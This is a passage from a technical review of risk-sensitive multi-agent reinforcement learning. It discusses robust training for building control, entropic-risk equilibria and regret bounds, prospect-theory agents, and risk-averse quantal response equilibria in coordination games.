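| Ordinary | 0.877 | 0.895 | 0.816 | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.654 |
| Group-robust | 0.624 | 0.499 | 0.508 | 0.624 | 0.383 | 0.520 |
| Robust, total variation | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.861 | 0.627 | 0.520 | 0.733 |
| Robust, contamination | 0.869 | 0.911 | 0.825 | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.682 |

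Training with total-variation sets beat ordinary training in all six columns. In the combined test it reduced the penalty by 33% with VDN, 8% with QMIX and 23% with QTRAN. With only five runs, the VDN gain is the only clear one, at about three standard errors. The QMIX gain of 0.042 is smaller than the standard error of either average.

The seasonal test may have been easy. If day 1 is 1 January, days 400 to 600 run from early February to late August of the following year, and most of those calendar dates also appear in the training period. That would explain why the ordinary teams still scored above 0.8.

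It would also help explain why the group-robust method did so much worse than ordinary training in Tucson. The ordinary teams had specialised in that climate, while the group-robust teams spread their training over five climates and planned for the worst of them. In New York, which no method had trained on, the group-robust method beat ordinary training with VDN but lost with QMIX and QTRAN, even though it had trained on more varied weather.

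The task may not suit that method, which looks for the group with the worst immediate reward. By the paper's formula, the reward depends on the current temperatures and the heating. A different climate mostly changes later temperatures, although Qu and colleagues say that reward functions can differ between climates. In the warehouse, by contrast, arriving packages affect the reward immediately.

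### Choosing the radius

In theory, the radius ρ should reflect how wrong the simulator might be. In practice, Qu and colleagues chose ρ for the building by training in Tucson and comparing the results in Tampa and Honolulu. This is a sensible way to find a policy that transfers well, but the chosen ρ is then a setting that worked in two other cities, not necessarily a bound on how far the real environment is from the simulator. The procedure also requires shifted environments for validation, so Tampa and Honolulu can no longer serve as independent tests, though New York still can.

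Qu and colleagues trained VDN and QMIX teams on a hard StarCraft map with three units against five, using contamination sets of different radii ρ. During testing, they added noise to the agents' observations of enemy positions. Small radii raised the win rate well above that of ordinary training. As ρ increased further, the win rate fell, which they attribute to excessive caution.

It is surprising that this method helps with noisy observations, since it plans for changes in how the environment responds. The *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* found that robustness to one kind of disturbance generally does not carry over to the other. The discount factor is another possible explanation. Hu and colleagues derive an error bound for learning from limited data in which a lower discount factor reduces estimation error but makes the agent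 more short-sighted. An intermediate value is best, so tuning the discount factor could produce the same rise and fall without any change in the environment.

### Performance in the training environment

Qu and colleagues report that robust training does not necessarily reduce a team's performance in the environment it trained in, and that it improved performance there in several cases. They say this is because robust training also reduces the errors that arise when agents see only part of the environment and act separately.

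The evidence for the improvement is thin, since it comes from the Tucson results in one set of charts, again with five runs per method. An improvement also can't be a property of the robust objective itself, because no policy can beat the optimal ordinary policy in the environment where that policy is optimal. If a robust team does better there, the ordinary team must have fallen short of its optimum, as QMIX did in the comparison with IBAL.

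The training settings suggest that it did fall short. Training lasted 600 simulated days, or 172,800 five-minute steps. The network that supplies the next-step values in the target was updated only every 25,000 steps, so at most six times. Each update extends the estimates about one step further ahead. Taken literally, these settings mean that the agents' value estimates cover roughly 35 minutes, while the task's intended horizon is a day.

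With values this rough, a lower discount factor could help for reasons unrelated to robustness. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) prove in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* that lowering it in a standard learning algorithm has the same effect as penalising large value estimates, once rewards and learning rates are rescaled. In small grid worlds, this made the estimates considerably more accurate when data were scarce.

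Tuning could also account for part of the gain. The robust teams used a radius chosen for its results in other cities, and the paper describes no such search for the ordinary teams. The *Empirical Study* found that choosing better training settings for each task raised performance without disturbances by 53% on average and robustness by 35%, without a robust objective. Those figures are biased upward because the researchers chose the settings using the same measures they reported. They also tested policy-gradient algorithms, not value factorisation. Still, gains of this size are large enough to account for most of the differences in the building table. The study also found that lower discount factors helped in tasks with short episodes.

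A fairer baseline would be an ordinary team whose discount factor had been tuned in Tampa and Honolulu, as ρ was. For contamination sets, that baseline would be identical to the robust method, so the total-variation results are better evidence that planning for a worst case has a benefit beyond tuning the discount factor. They were higher than the contamination results in all six columns of the table, although most of the margins are within the noise.

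## Players with unequal risk attitudes: whose caution the equilibrium serves

A team with a shared reward can plan for one worst case, but agents that act for different people have no common measure of which outcome is worst. In an example from Ghaemi and colleagues, passengers in self-driving cars may disagree about how much safety to give up for punctuality, yet their cars must share the roads.

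### One risk parameter for each player

Fei and Xu (2024), in *Taming Equilibrium Bias in Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study Markov games in which player m maximises

V_m = (1/β_m) log E[exp(β_m R_m)].

This is entropic risk with β = −τ. A player with negative β is risk-averse, one with positive β is risk-seeking, and one with β near 0 is risk-neutral. V_m replaces expected return in the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

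The exponential of a sum is a product, which gives this objective a simple recursion. Let Q_m be the player's value after the joint action a in state s. The current reward r_m is known once the players have acted, so it comes out of the expectation as a factor:

exp(β_m Q_m(s, a)) = exp(β_m r_m(s, a)) × E[exp(β_m V_m(s′))].

This is the exponential Bellman equation, which Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021) used to analyse single agents in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. When β is negative, a higher value makes the exponential smaller, so a risk-averse player minimises the left-hand side.

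For example, the joint plan is worth −0.68 to a player with β = −0.1. If the player first receives a sure 5, the exponential is multiplied by e^(−0.5) and the total is worth 4.32, exactly 5 more. Rewards already collected therefore never change the next choice when returns are undiscounted, whereas under static CVaR they can. With discounting, applying entropic risk to the whole return is a different objective from applying it at every step.

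The rules of the game can determine whose risk attitude shapes the outcome. Suppose the joint plan fails one time in ten even if both players join. The plan is then worth 7 to a risk-neutral player and −0.68 to a cautious one with β = −0.1, so the cautious player takes the safe 5 and the other has to do the same. If either player could launch the plan for both, the risk-neutral player would decide. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) similarly finds that requiring unanimity makes a group more risk-averse, while letting any one member approve makes it more risk-seeking.

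### A score that can hide one player's losses

Learning algorithms only approximate an equilibrium, so at least one player could do better by changing its policy. In each episode, a player's shortfall is the value of its best response to the others minus the value it gets. Fei and Xu define naive regret as the sum, over all K episodes, of the largest shortfall of any player in that episode.

For a strongly risk-sensitive player, some regret is unavoidable, and it grows with the factor

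Φ(β) = (exp(|β|H) − 1) / (|β|H),

where H is the number of steps and each reward is between 0 and 1. Fei and Xu prove that in some games every algorithm has a naive regret of at least about Φ(β*) × H√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here β* belongs to the most risk-sensitive player, whether averse or seeking. An algorithm can therefore look nearly optimal as long as nobody loses more than that player might have to.

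Suppose two players have β = −0.1 and β = −0.5, and they play a million episodes of ten steps each. Φ is 1.72 for the first player and 29.5 for the second, and the second player's value sets the benchmark at an average shortfall of 0.295 per episode. In Fei and Xu's example game, each player has a good action and a bad one, and each player's choice affects only that player. Algorithm A below always gives the first player the bad action, for a shortfall of exactly 0.295 per episode. A single-agent algorithm could have kept that player's shortfall to around 0.017, up to constants and other factors.

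| | Shortfall, β = −0.1 | Shortfall, β = −0.5 | Naive score | Risk-balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 0.295 | 0 | 0.295 | 0.172 |
| Algorithm B | 0.017 | 0.295 | 0.295 | 0.010 |

The naive score cannot distinguish between the two algorithms. Fei and Xu use the term "equilibrium bias" for the neglect of the less risk-sensitive player. Their risk-balanced regret divides each player's shortfall by that player's Φ before taking the largest result, which reveals the problem with A.

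Dividing the naive lower bound by Φ(β*) gives a lower bound of about H√K for the risk-balanced regret. An algorithm that matches this bound must do nearly as well for each player as that player's difficulty allows. Such an algorithm also meets the naive benchmark, so the new guarantee is stronger.

But "balanced" losses need not be equal. Under Algorithm B, the more cautious player's shortfall is 17 times the other's. An algorithm that held both shortfalls to 0.1 would rank above B on the naive score but below it on the risk-balanced score. Risk-balanced regret is a good test of whether an algorithm has neglected a player who was easy to serve, but it is less convincing as a definition of fairness because it discounts losses to the players who are hardest to serve.

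The lower bound also requires log log K to be at least a constant times |β*|(H − 1). If that constant is 1, the example needs about 10³⁹ episodes. For realistic numbers of episodes, the same proof gives a bound that grows only like exp(|β*|H/2), so Φ may overstate how much regret is unavoidable.

### Learning the equilibrium

Fei and Xu's algorithm, MARS-VI, controls all the players during training. Before each episode it does the following:

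1. It estimates the transition probabilities from past episodes.
2. Working backwards from the last step, it calculates an optimistic and a pessimistic value for every player, using the exponential Bellman equation. The gap between them is wide for joint actions with little data.
3. In each state, it solves a one-step game for the chosen type of equilibrium. The payoffs are the exponentials of the optimistic values, with a minus sign for risk-averse players.

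The players then follow the resulting policies for one episode. After the last episode, the algorithm returns the policies from the episode with the smallest gap between optimistic and pessimistic values.

Ordinary equilibrium solvers work in the third step because a player's expected exponential is a plain average over the joint actions, so risk aversion changes the payoffs but not the kind of game.

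With high probability, the risk-balanced regret is at most about √(K H⁴ S² A), where S is the number of states and A the number of joint actions. This matches the lower bound's dependence on K. With probability at least 2/3, each player's shortfall is at most ε × Φ(β_m) after about H⁴S²A/ε² episodes. The bound grows with the number of joint actions, a problem known as the curse of multiagency. Fei and Xu report no experiments.

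The regret formula makes the guarantee look much stronger than it is for strongly risk-averse players, because Φ has only moved from the bound into the definition. The table shows this for ten steps, where no shortfall can exceed 10.

| β | Φ | Shortfall allowed when ε = 0.1 | Episodes needed for the same shortfall, relative to a risk-neutral player |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| −0.1 or 0.1 | 1.72 | 0.17 | 3 |
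| −0.5 or 0.5 | 29.5 | 2.9 | 869 |
| −1 or 1 | 2,203 | 220 (no guarantee) | 4.9 million |

Doubling the number of steps has the same effect on Φ as doubling β.

This difficulty comes from rare events. Suppose a player with β = −1 normally receives a return of 10 but receives 0 with probability e^(−10), about once in 22,000 episodes. Its expected return falls by less than 0.0005, but its entropic value falls by 0.69. To evaluate a policy, the player therefore has to know about disasters it will almost never see. Fei and Xu's hard games use this kind of uncertainty, with rare jackpots replacing disasters when players are risk-seeking.

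Earlier single-agent regret bounds contained an extra factor of exp(|β|H²), about 5 × 10²¹ for β = −0.5 and ten steps. Fei, Yang and colleagues eliminated it by tracking errors in the exponentials directly and shrinking the exploration bonus towards the end of the episode. The bounds still grow exponentially, and this is not just a matter of units, since *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that regret is on the same scale as reward.

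Mortensen and Talebi (2025), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, reach a similar conclusion for a single agent that has a simulator and applies entropic risk at every step. Their upper bound on the number of samples needed grows with exp(2|β|/(1 − γ)) and their lower bound with exp(|β|/(1 − γ)), for both risk-averse and risk-seeking agents. With γ = 0.99 and |β| = 0.1, these factors are about 490 million and 22,000. A designer who wants a very cautious agent may need to give it information about rare disasters, since ordinary experience will contain too few of them.

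### Losses, reference points and distorted odds

Entropic risk treats gains and losses as points on one scale, but people usually don't. Cumulative prospect theory, developed by Tversky and Kahneman, measures outcomes from a reference point and gives losses more weight than equal gains. It also exaggerates small probabilities and understates large ones. With the typical parameters listed by Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x is worth −2.25 x^0.88. The weight on a probability p is

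w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c),

where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With several outcomes, the theory applies w to the probability of doing at least as well, or at least as badly, as each outcome.

The player gives the joint plan's 90% chance of success a weight of 0.71 and its 10% chance of failure a weight of 0.17. The player's choice then depends on what they regard as normal.

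| Reference point | Joint plan | Safe action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 4.12 | safe |
| 5 | −3.57 | 0 | safe |
| 10 | −7.64 | −9.27 | joint plan |

Under prospect theory, a player who expects to get 10 sees a safe 5 as a sure loss and gambles to avoid it. An entropic objective with a fixed β cannot reproduce this switch from caution to gambling, because adding a sure amount to every return never changes which option it favors. Prospect theory also lacks the convexity that allows other risk measures to be interpreted as a game against an adversary.

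An equilibrium may also require a player to mix two actions that it values equally. Under expected utility, and therefore under entropic risk, any mixture is as good as either action alone, but under prospect theory a mixture can be worse than both. The player then refuses to randomise, and a Nash equilibrium may not exist. Waldner and colleagues use a weaker concept from Leclerc's thesis, equilibrium in beliefs, in which each player picks a definite action and the probabilities describe what others expect it to do.

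### Loss aversion in a network

*Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Network Aggregative Markov Games* (Ghaemi, Kebriaei and colleagues, 2024) trains agents with these preferences. In a network aggregative game, an agent's reward depends on the state, its own action and a weighted sum of its neighbours' actions. The agent can therefore treat that sum as another random feature of its environment, without knowing the neighbours' policies or rewards.

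The method is a distributed actor-critic, in which every agent has its own policy (the actor) and value estimates (the critic). The critic samples possible values of the next reward plus the discounted future value, sorts them from worst to best, and applies the prospect-theory weights. The actor then changes in the direction that raises this subjective value. Its gradient weights each state by how often it would occur under the agent's distorted probabilities. The calculation requires the environment's transition probabilities, and the convergence proof applies only when values are stored in a table, which limits the method to small problems.

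Ghaemi and colleagues prove convergence to a unique subjective equilibrium, where each agent's policy is best according to its own distorted valuation. The proof assumes that the agents' value gradients satisfy a joint condition that rules out other equilibria. As printed, the proof also needs some signs reversed, because it treats values as costs to minimise. They acknowledge that the gradient condition is hard to verify in any experiment, and that without it they can guarantee only a locally optimal policy for each agent.

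In one experiment, four agents chose how much to engage with one another, from 0 to 2. Every agent received a safe reward averaging 0.5. An agent that chose more than 0 also received its action times the average of the others' actions times a coefficient between −2.5 and 2.5. Agents with higher loss aversion chose 0 more often. In the clearest comparison, one agent's loss aversion rose from 2.6 to 3.2 while the other three stayed at 2.6. Comparisons with the risk-neutral group are less clear because those agents used a different value approximation.

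Withdrawal can reinforce itself in this game. If all of an agent's neighbours choose 0, the agent earns nothing extra by engaging, so it has no reason to return. One group's loss aversion can thus remove opportunities for agents that don't share it. The experiment measured how often agents withdrew but not how much expected return they gave up.

Waldner and colleagues paired simulated humans, who followed prospect theory, with ordinary reward-maximising learners in seven two-player games. Neither type had a clear overall advantage. The simulated humans never beat their opponents in a game where each player preferred a different meeting place, but did about as well as them in Chicken. In Matching Pennies, strategies moved up to 40 percentage points from equilibrium with little effect on rewards.

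Their evidence that prospect-theory preferences eliminate equilibria is weaker. In a game chosen to have no equilibrium for players with these preferences, every pair settled on fixed actions, including pairs of ordinary learners. But with the payoffs as printed, one of the first player's actions is always better than the other, so the game has an ordinary equilibrium in fixed actions.

### Which balance should training pursue?

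Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, distinguish two roles for an agent. A proxy copies its user's attitude to risk, while an off-the-shelf tool has an attitude that its developer sets or tightly limits. If every person has a proxy, nobody needs to average their attitudes, but the designer still has to decide how to distribute training errors. The naive and risk-balanced scores distribute them differently.

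Some groups, such as investors in a pension fund, have to share a single policy. *Optimal collective investment under regulatory uncertainty* (2026) maximises a weighted sum of the investors' utilities and then divides the final wealth among them. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) places such sums in a wider family that also includes the product of utilities and the utility of the worst-off person.

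These rules can give different answers even in a small example. Suppose the joint plan, with its 10% chance of failure, gives equal payoffs to two people, one risk-neutral and the other with β = −0.06.

| | Risk-neutral person | Cautious person | Sum | Product | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint plan | 7 | 3.19 | 10.19 | 22.3 | 3.19 |
| Safe action | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |

Maximising the sum selects the plan, as does a single agent with the average β of −0.03, while maximising the product or the minimum selects safety. There is a good argument for the sum if the two can make payments to each other. The risk-neutral person can pay the cautious one 1.9 in every outcome, which leaves them with 5.1 and 5.09 respectively, and both then prefer the plan. Without such payments, maximising the sum makes the cautious person bear a risk that they would have refused.

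All these rules assume that the designer knows people's risk attitudes. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that hypothetical choices do not predict real ones and that different ways of measuring risk attitudes give inconsistent results. One response, described in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), is to train over a range of prospect-theory parameters. This produces personalised policies without human data at the start, but the right policy for each user still has to be identified later.

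Errors in measuring β also affect the risk-balanced guarantee. In a ten-step game, recording someone's β as −0.5 when it is really −0.4 raises their Φ from 13.4 to 29.5. Their agent then plays more cautiously than they would like, and its shortfall may more than double.

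## Risk-averse quantal response equilibrium: caution about other players' choices

Fei and Xu's algorithm must solve a one-step game in every state, but finding a Nash equilibrium of such a game is intractable in general. In *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics*, Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2025) propose using a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQRE) instead. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, players choose noisily and each is cautious about what the others will do. If the players are noisy and cautious enough, standard learning algorithms can find an RQRE whatever the payoffs are.

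### Noisy choices and an imagined adversary

McKelvey and Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium in 1995 to describe people who make mistakes. A player with a quantal response chooses better actions more often but gives every action some chance. In the common logit version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(value/ε). If the partner joins with probability 0.9, the joint plan is worth 7 and the safe action 5, so a logit player attempts the plan 88% of the time at ε = 1 and 55% at ε = 10.

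Mazumdar and colleagues use a larger ε to mean more noise, while Gonzales and colleagues use it to mean less. In this report, a larger ε always means more noise.

The second change is an adversary like the one behind entropic risk, except that it alters only the other players' strategies. Player i chooses its policy πᵢ to maximise

min over p of { E[Rᵢ under πᵢ and p] + (1/τᵢ) D(p, π₋ᵢ) } − εᵢ ν(πᵢ).

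Here π₋ᵢ is the other players' actual policies, p is the adversary's version of them, and D penalises the difference between the two, for example with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The last term produces the noise, because ν is smallest when the player chooses uniformly at random. In an RQRE, every player's policy maximises this objective given the others' policies.

| Caution τ | Noise ε | What the players do |
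|---|---|---|
| near 0 | near 0 | Nash equilibrium |
| near 0 | moderate | quantal response equilibrium |
| very large | near 0 | security strategies |
| any | very large | choose uniformly at random |

The noise also addresses a weakness of entropic risk, whose adversary cannot raise an event's probability from zero. In an RQRE, every action has a positive probability, so the adversary can increase it.

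The adversary cannot change the player's own randomness. Fiat and Papadimitriou showed in 2010 that an equilibrium may not exist if players are also averse to the risk this randomness creates. But leaving it out can hide risk. Suppose a player earns 10 for going the same way as its partner, left or right, and nothing otherwise. If it flips a coin, it earns 5 on average whichever way the partner goes, so the objective treats the coin flip as riskless even though every round yields 10 or 0. Mazumdar and colleagues also analyse a version that scores each action separately before averaging. If the partner is equally likely to go left or right, this version values the coin flip at only 3.8 under entropic risk with τ = 0.1.

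### Solving the joint plan

Suppose both players have the same ε and τ, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the noise term is a log barrier, ν(π) = −Σ log π(a), which makes it infinitely costly to rule out an action. Let x be the probability that each player joins. A player's average return is 5 + 5x if its partner joins and 5 − 25x if not, a difference of 30x. The adversary therefore lowers the partner's joining probability from x to

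x̃ = x / (x + (1 − x) e^(30τx)).

At these odds, joining is worth 30x̃ − 20 and the safe action 5. The player raises x until the advantage of joining balances the noise term:

30x̃ − 25 = ε (1/(1 − x) − 1/x).

At τ = 0.1 and ε = 10, the solution is x ≈ 0.29, so each player joins 29% of the time but plans as if the other joined only 15% of the time. The average return is about 0.3, far below the 5 that both would get by playing safe. Most of that loss comes from the noise in their choices, since players who thought joining was this risky would not join if they always chose the action they rated best.

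### Why Nash equilibria are hard to find

In a Nash equilibrium with mixed strategies, each player's probabilities have to make the other players indifferent between the actions they use. For two players, the probabilities are easy to find once we know which actions each player uses, because they solve a set of linear equations. But with 20 actions each, there are about a trillion combinations of action sets to try. Learning doesn't reliably find an equilibrium either, because best responses jump from one action to another and the players can cycle without converging. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even with two players, so a fast method for every game would also solve a large class of other problems that computer scientists believe to be hard.

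Noise smooths the jumps, but without risk aversion, the amount needed depends on the sizes of the payoffs and the number of actions. Risk aversion alone doesn't make the problem tractable, and it can remove structure that would have helped. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024) gives a two-player zero-sum game in which both players can prefer the same change of strategy once they are risk-averse.

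### One adversary per player

The solution is to treat each imagined adversary as a player, which turns the n-player game into a "lifted" game with 2n players. Each adversary chooses p to minimise its own player's objective. The reward and penalty terms have opposite signs in the player's and adversary's objectives, so they cancel when the two objectives are added. This leaves only the noise terms, which don't depend on the payoffs.

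This makes the lifted game behave much like a zero-sum one. All 2n players can use no-regret learning methods, such as simple gradient steps. Over time, a no-regret learner does about as well on average as the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have. When everyone learns this way, the joint history of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. In the lifted game, averaging each player's strategies over that history removes the correlation and gives an RQRE of the original game.

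The proof requires the noise to outweigh the curvature of the risk penalties. For each player, let ξᵢ* be the smallest multiple of the partner's noise term ν that, when subtracted from D/τᵢ, makes the result concave in the partner's strategy. With two players, the condition is

ε₁ε₂ ≥ ξ₁*ξ₂*.

For entropic risk with log-barrier noise, ξᵢ* = 1/τᵢ, so the condition becomes ε₁ε₂τ₁τ₂ ≥ 1. The same holds for logit noise if the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with its arguments reversed. The condition can hold even if one player hardly errs, as long as the other is noisy enough. Changing the units of reward doesn't affect it, because ε and τ rescale in opposite directions. With more than two players, each player's ε must be at least the sum of the other players' ξ* values for that player. Ten players with τ = 0.1 would each need ε of at least 90.

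The condition doesn't depend on the payoffs, but the payoffs determine what it costs. In the joint-plan game with equal parameters, it requires ετ ≥ 1:

| ε | τ | ετ | Each player joins | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 29% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4% | 4.1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.4% | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.4%, 92% or 97% | 4.9, 7.5 or 9.1 |

The last row does not satisfy the condition and has three equilibria, one of which is nearly as good as perfect cooperation. None of the first three rows has an equilibrium that good. The two equations above imply that whenever ετ ≥ 1, each player joins less than half the time. The players are either so noisy that the plan usually fails or so cautious that they rarely try it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a game this small can be solved without it. The theorem guarantees that players can find an equilibrium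 when the condition holds, but in a coordination game that equilibrium may be a poor one.

### Fitting human play

Mazumdar and colleagues compared RQREs with how people played 13 versions of matching pennies in laboratory experiments. Twelve came from Selten and Chmura (2008) and one from Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2003). In the 2003 game, the first player's safer action pays 200 or 160 and the riskier one pays 370 or 10, and the second player faces a similar choice. At the Nash equilibrium, the first player takes the safer action 53% of the time and the second player 47%.

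For every game, Mazumdar and colleagues found values of ε and τ within the tractable region that reproduced people's average strategies to within 1%. The region is therefore wide enough to include human behaviour, but the close fit is weak evidence that people play this way. Average play in a two-by-two game consists of only two numbers, one probability for each player, and they fitted four parameters to those numbers separately for each game. A stronger test would fit the parameters on some games and predict play in the others. Mazumdar and colleagues do cite Goeree and colleagues' finding that models with both noise and risk aversion predict play better than models with only one.

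### From one-shot games to large environments

In a Markov game, the players can work backwards from the last step, as in DR-NVI, and solve for an RQRE in each state. Mazumdar and colleagues tried this with two agents on a six-by-six grid with a cliff, where the agents' positions relative to each other affected how likely they were to slip. When the second agent was very cautious, it stayed out of the way and never reached its goal. When it was less cautious, it went ahead, and the first agent waited in a corner for it to pass.

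This method needs a table entry for every state and joint action. Gonzales and colleagues replace the table with a linear function of d known features in an algorithm called RQRE-OVI, short for optimistic value iteration. It gives each player two adversaries, since risk from the environment and risk from other players need separate treatment. Written in terms of returns, the two steps are

Qᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + min over P̃ of { E[Vᵢ(s′)] + penalty(P̃, P) }

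Vᵢ(s) = min over p of { E[Qᵢ(s, a) under πᵢ and p] + penalty(p, π₋ᵢ) } − εᵢ ν(πᵢ).

The first adversary changes the transition probabilities from P to P̃, and the second changes the other players' strategies. A designer can give them different allowances, for example to trust a well-tested simulator but not an unfamiliar partner. (The recursions printed in both papers add rewards to later values defined as losses, so one sign has to change.)

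Before each episode, the algorithm works backwards from the last step. It fits the weights of Q to past experience by regression and adds an exploration bonus for combinations of features that are rare in that experience. It then solves for an approximate RQRE in the states it needs, and the players follow the resulting policies for one episode.

Regret here is the sum over K episodes of the most that any player could have gained by changing its own policy, measured by that player's own noisy, risk-adjusted objective. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it is at most

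L B √(K d³ H³) + K H (e_env + L(e_opp + e_eq)).

The first term comes from learning with limited data. It grows with the square root of K, so its average per episode shrinks. H is the number of steps, and L measures how much the environment's risk measure can magnify errors in later values. For entropic risk, L is at most 1. B is the largest possible value, which is H(1 + ε log A) when each player has A actions, so more noise (a larger ε) raises the bound.

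The second term adds up the errors in the estimated environment risk (e_env), the estimated risk from opponents (e_opp) and the approximate equilibrium (e_eq). These errors don't average out over training. With L = 1, 75 steps and an error of 0.01 from each source, they add 2.25 to the bound in every episode. For a given solver accuracy, greater risk aversion makes e_eq smaller.

The bound is of little use for training runs of realistic length. Gonzales and colleagues' first experiment used 200 features and 5,000 episodes of 75 steps each. Even with L = 1 and B = 75, the first term averages about two million per episode, although no return can exceed 75 when rewards are at most 1 per step. It would take over three trillion episodes to reduce that average to 75. Low regret also doesn't mean a high return, since two players who always play safe may have no regret.

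### Smooth changes where Nash play jumps

Payoffs learned from data always contain small errors, and a small error can make a Nash solver return a completely different policy. Gonzales and colleagues give an example in which two players each earn 1 if both choose the first action, α if both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. A solver that selects the better of the two coordinated outcomes has both players choose the first action when α is 0.99 and the second when it is 1.01. If the estimate of α is above 1 in some episodes and below 1 in others, the players keep switching actions.

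Quantal responses can remove the jump. With logit noise of ε = 1 and no risk aversion, each player chooses the first action 50% of the time at α = 1 and about 47% at α = 1.1. However, the players then coordinate only about half the time and earn about 0.5 each instead of 1.

Gonzales and colleagues prove that an RQRE changes by at most a constant times the error in the payoffs, but they assume that each one-step game has only one equilibrium. They justify this assumption by the strong concavity of each player's objective. Strong concavity gives each player a single best response to the others' strategies, but the game can still have several equilibria. Their example has three quantal response equilibria at α = 1 when ε is below 0.5 and the players are risk-neutral. So an RQRE solver can also jump between equilibria unless the noise or caution is high enough for the game's payoffs.

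The theorem of Mazumdar and colleagues doesn't close this gap. They point out that their condition does not by itself guarantee uniqueness. The theorem also doesn't cover entropic risk with logit noise, the combination that Gonzales and colleagues work out in detail. No finite ξ* exists for that combination, because the curvature of the risk penalty grows without limit as an action's probability approaches zero.

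### Self-play and cross-play

Gonzales and colleagues compared RQRE-OVI with two similar algorithms: QRE-OVI, which has noise but no risk aversion, and NQ-OVI, which solves for a Nash equilibrium in each state. They tested agents with the partners they trained with (self-play) and with partners who made unexpected moves or trained with a different algorithm (cross-play). In the paper's theory, a larger τ means more caution, but in its account of the experiments, a smaller τ does. The results below follow the experimental account, which fits how the agents behaved.

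The first environment was a version of Stag Hunt on a nine-by-nine grid. Two agents earned 4 each if they met while both carried a stag, and 2 each if both carried a hare. If they carried different animals, the agent with the stag got nothing and the other got 2. Less cautious RQRE-OVI agents learned to hunt stag and had a team return of nearly 60 in self-play, while the most cautious ones hunted hare and got about 20. QRE-OVI and NQ-OVI agents also learned to hunt stag, with returns between those two.

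When the partner sometimes made a fixed move instead of following its policy, the cautious teams kept most of their return, while the stag hunters lost much of theirs. But the published comparison divides each team's return by its return with a normal partner, so it doesn't show which team's return was higher. A team that starts at 60 can lose two thirds of its return and still match one that stays at 20. Caution made returns more predictable here, but not necessarily higher, even with unreliable partners.

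The evidence is better from Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup in a small shared kitchen. In self-play, QRE-OVI and all the RQRE-OVI versions did at least about as well as NQ-OVI, so caution did little harm there. Gonzales and colleagues suggest that the Nash solver kept switching between equilibria, which would disrupt the division of labour. When the partner made a fixed move 30% of the time, moderately cautious agents kept 60–80% of their return, while NQ-OVI, QRE-OVI and the less cautious RQRE-OVI agents kept less than 40%. The noise alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

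Gonzales and colleagues also paired RQRE-OVI agents with NQ-OVI agents they hadn't trained with. The RQRE-OVI agent almost always earned at least as much reward as its partner, and moderately cautious ones earned two to three times as much. Both agents receive the same reward when either delivers a soup, so the difference must come from the smaller rewards for steps such as picking up a plate. It may mean that the cautious agent did more of the work, but it doesn't show that the pair delivered more soup than two NQ-OVI agents that hadn't trained together would have. SRPO's experiments address free-riding more directly.

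### Other ways to be cautious about players

Several other equilibrium concepts include caution about other players, and they can lead to different actions in the same situation. Slumbers and colleagues (2023) subtract a penalty for the variance that the other agents' choices cause in a player's payoff. Like other variance penalties, this also penalizes an action for unexpectedly high payoffs. Slumbers and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists, but Gonzales and colleagues note that finding one is intractable in general.

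Yekkehkhany, Murray and Nagi (2020) consider players who meet only once and so can't rely on long-run averages. In their risk-averse equilibrium, each player takes the action most likely to turn out best in a single round. The joint plan beats the safe action 90% of the time, so this player attempts it, and would still do so if the loss from failure were 2,000 instead of 20. The rule therefore protects against frequent disappointment but not against rare disasters. Yekkehkhany et al. prove that such equilibria exist in all finite games.

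Eriksson and colleagues (2022) focus on uncertainty about the other players' types, meaning what they want and which policies they might follow. This matters most when the same players meet repeatedly. Suppose an agent attempts the joint plan ten times. If its partner has a 10% chance of failing to join each time, independently of the other attempts, the agent's total averages 70, and the mean of its worst 10% of totals is about 15. If instead 10% of partners never join and the rest always do, the average is still 70, but the mean of the worst 10% is −200. An adversary who shifts the odds separately in each round treats the two cases alike at the start, although in the second case an agent that can identify its partner's type should stop after the first failure.

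Lanzetti and colleagues (2025) have each player prepare for the worst strategies within a fixed distance of the others' actual strategies. They measure distance by optimal transport, which multiplies the probability moved by how far it moves. For example, if a partner chooses a driving speed, moving some probability from 50 to 51 km/h uses little of the allowed distance, and moving the same probability from 50 to 90 uses much more. The Kullback–Leibler divergence ignores how similar the actions are. Optimal transport also allows the worst-case strategies to include actions that the partner never takes, so this kind of caution works without noise. With only two actions a distance of 1 apart, it reduces to letting the joining probability fall by ρ.

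As the radius grows, Lanzetti and colleagues' equilibrium moves from Nash play to security strategies, and it exists under the same assumptions as a Nash equilibrium. Gonzales and colleagues write it as an RQRE without noise, using a penalty that is zero inside the allowed distance and infinite outside it. Their stability and regret guarantees for RQRE-OVI do not apply to this equilibrium because the penalty changes too abruptly.

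## SRPO: risk aversion that improved cooperation
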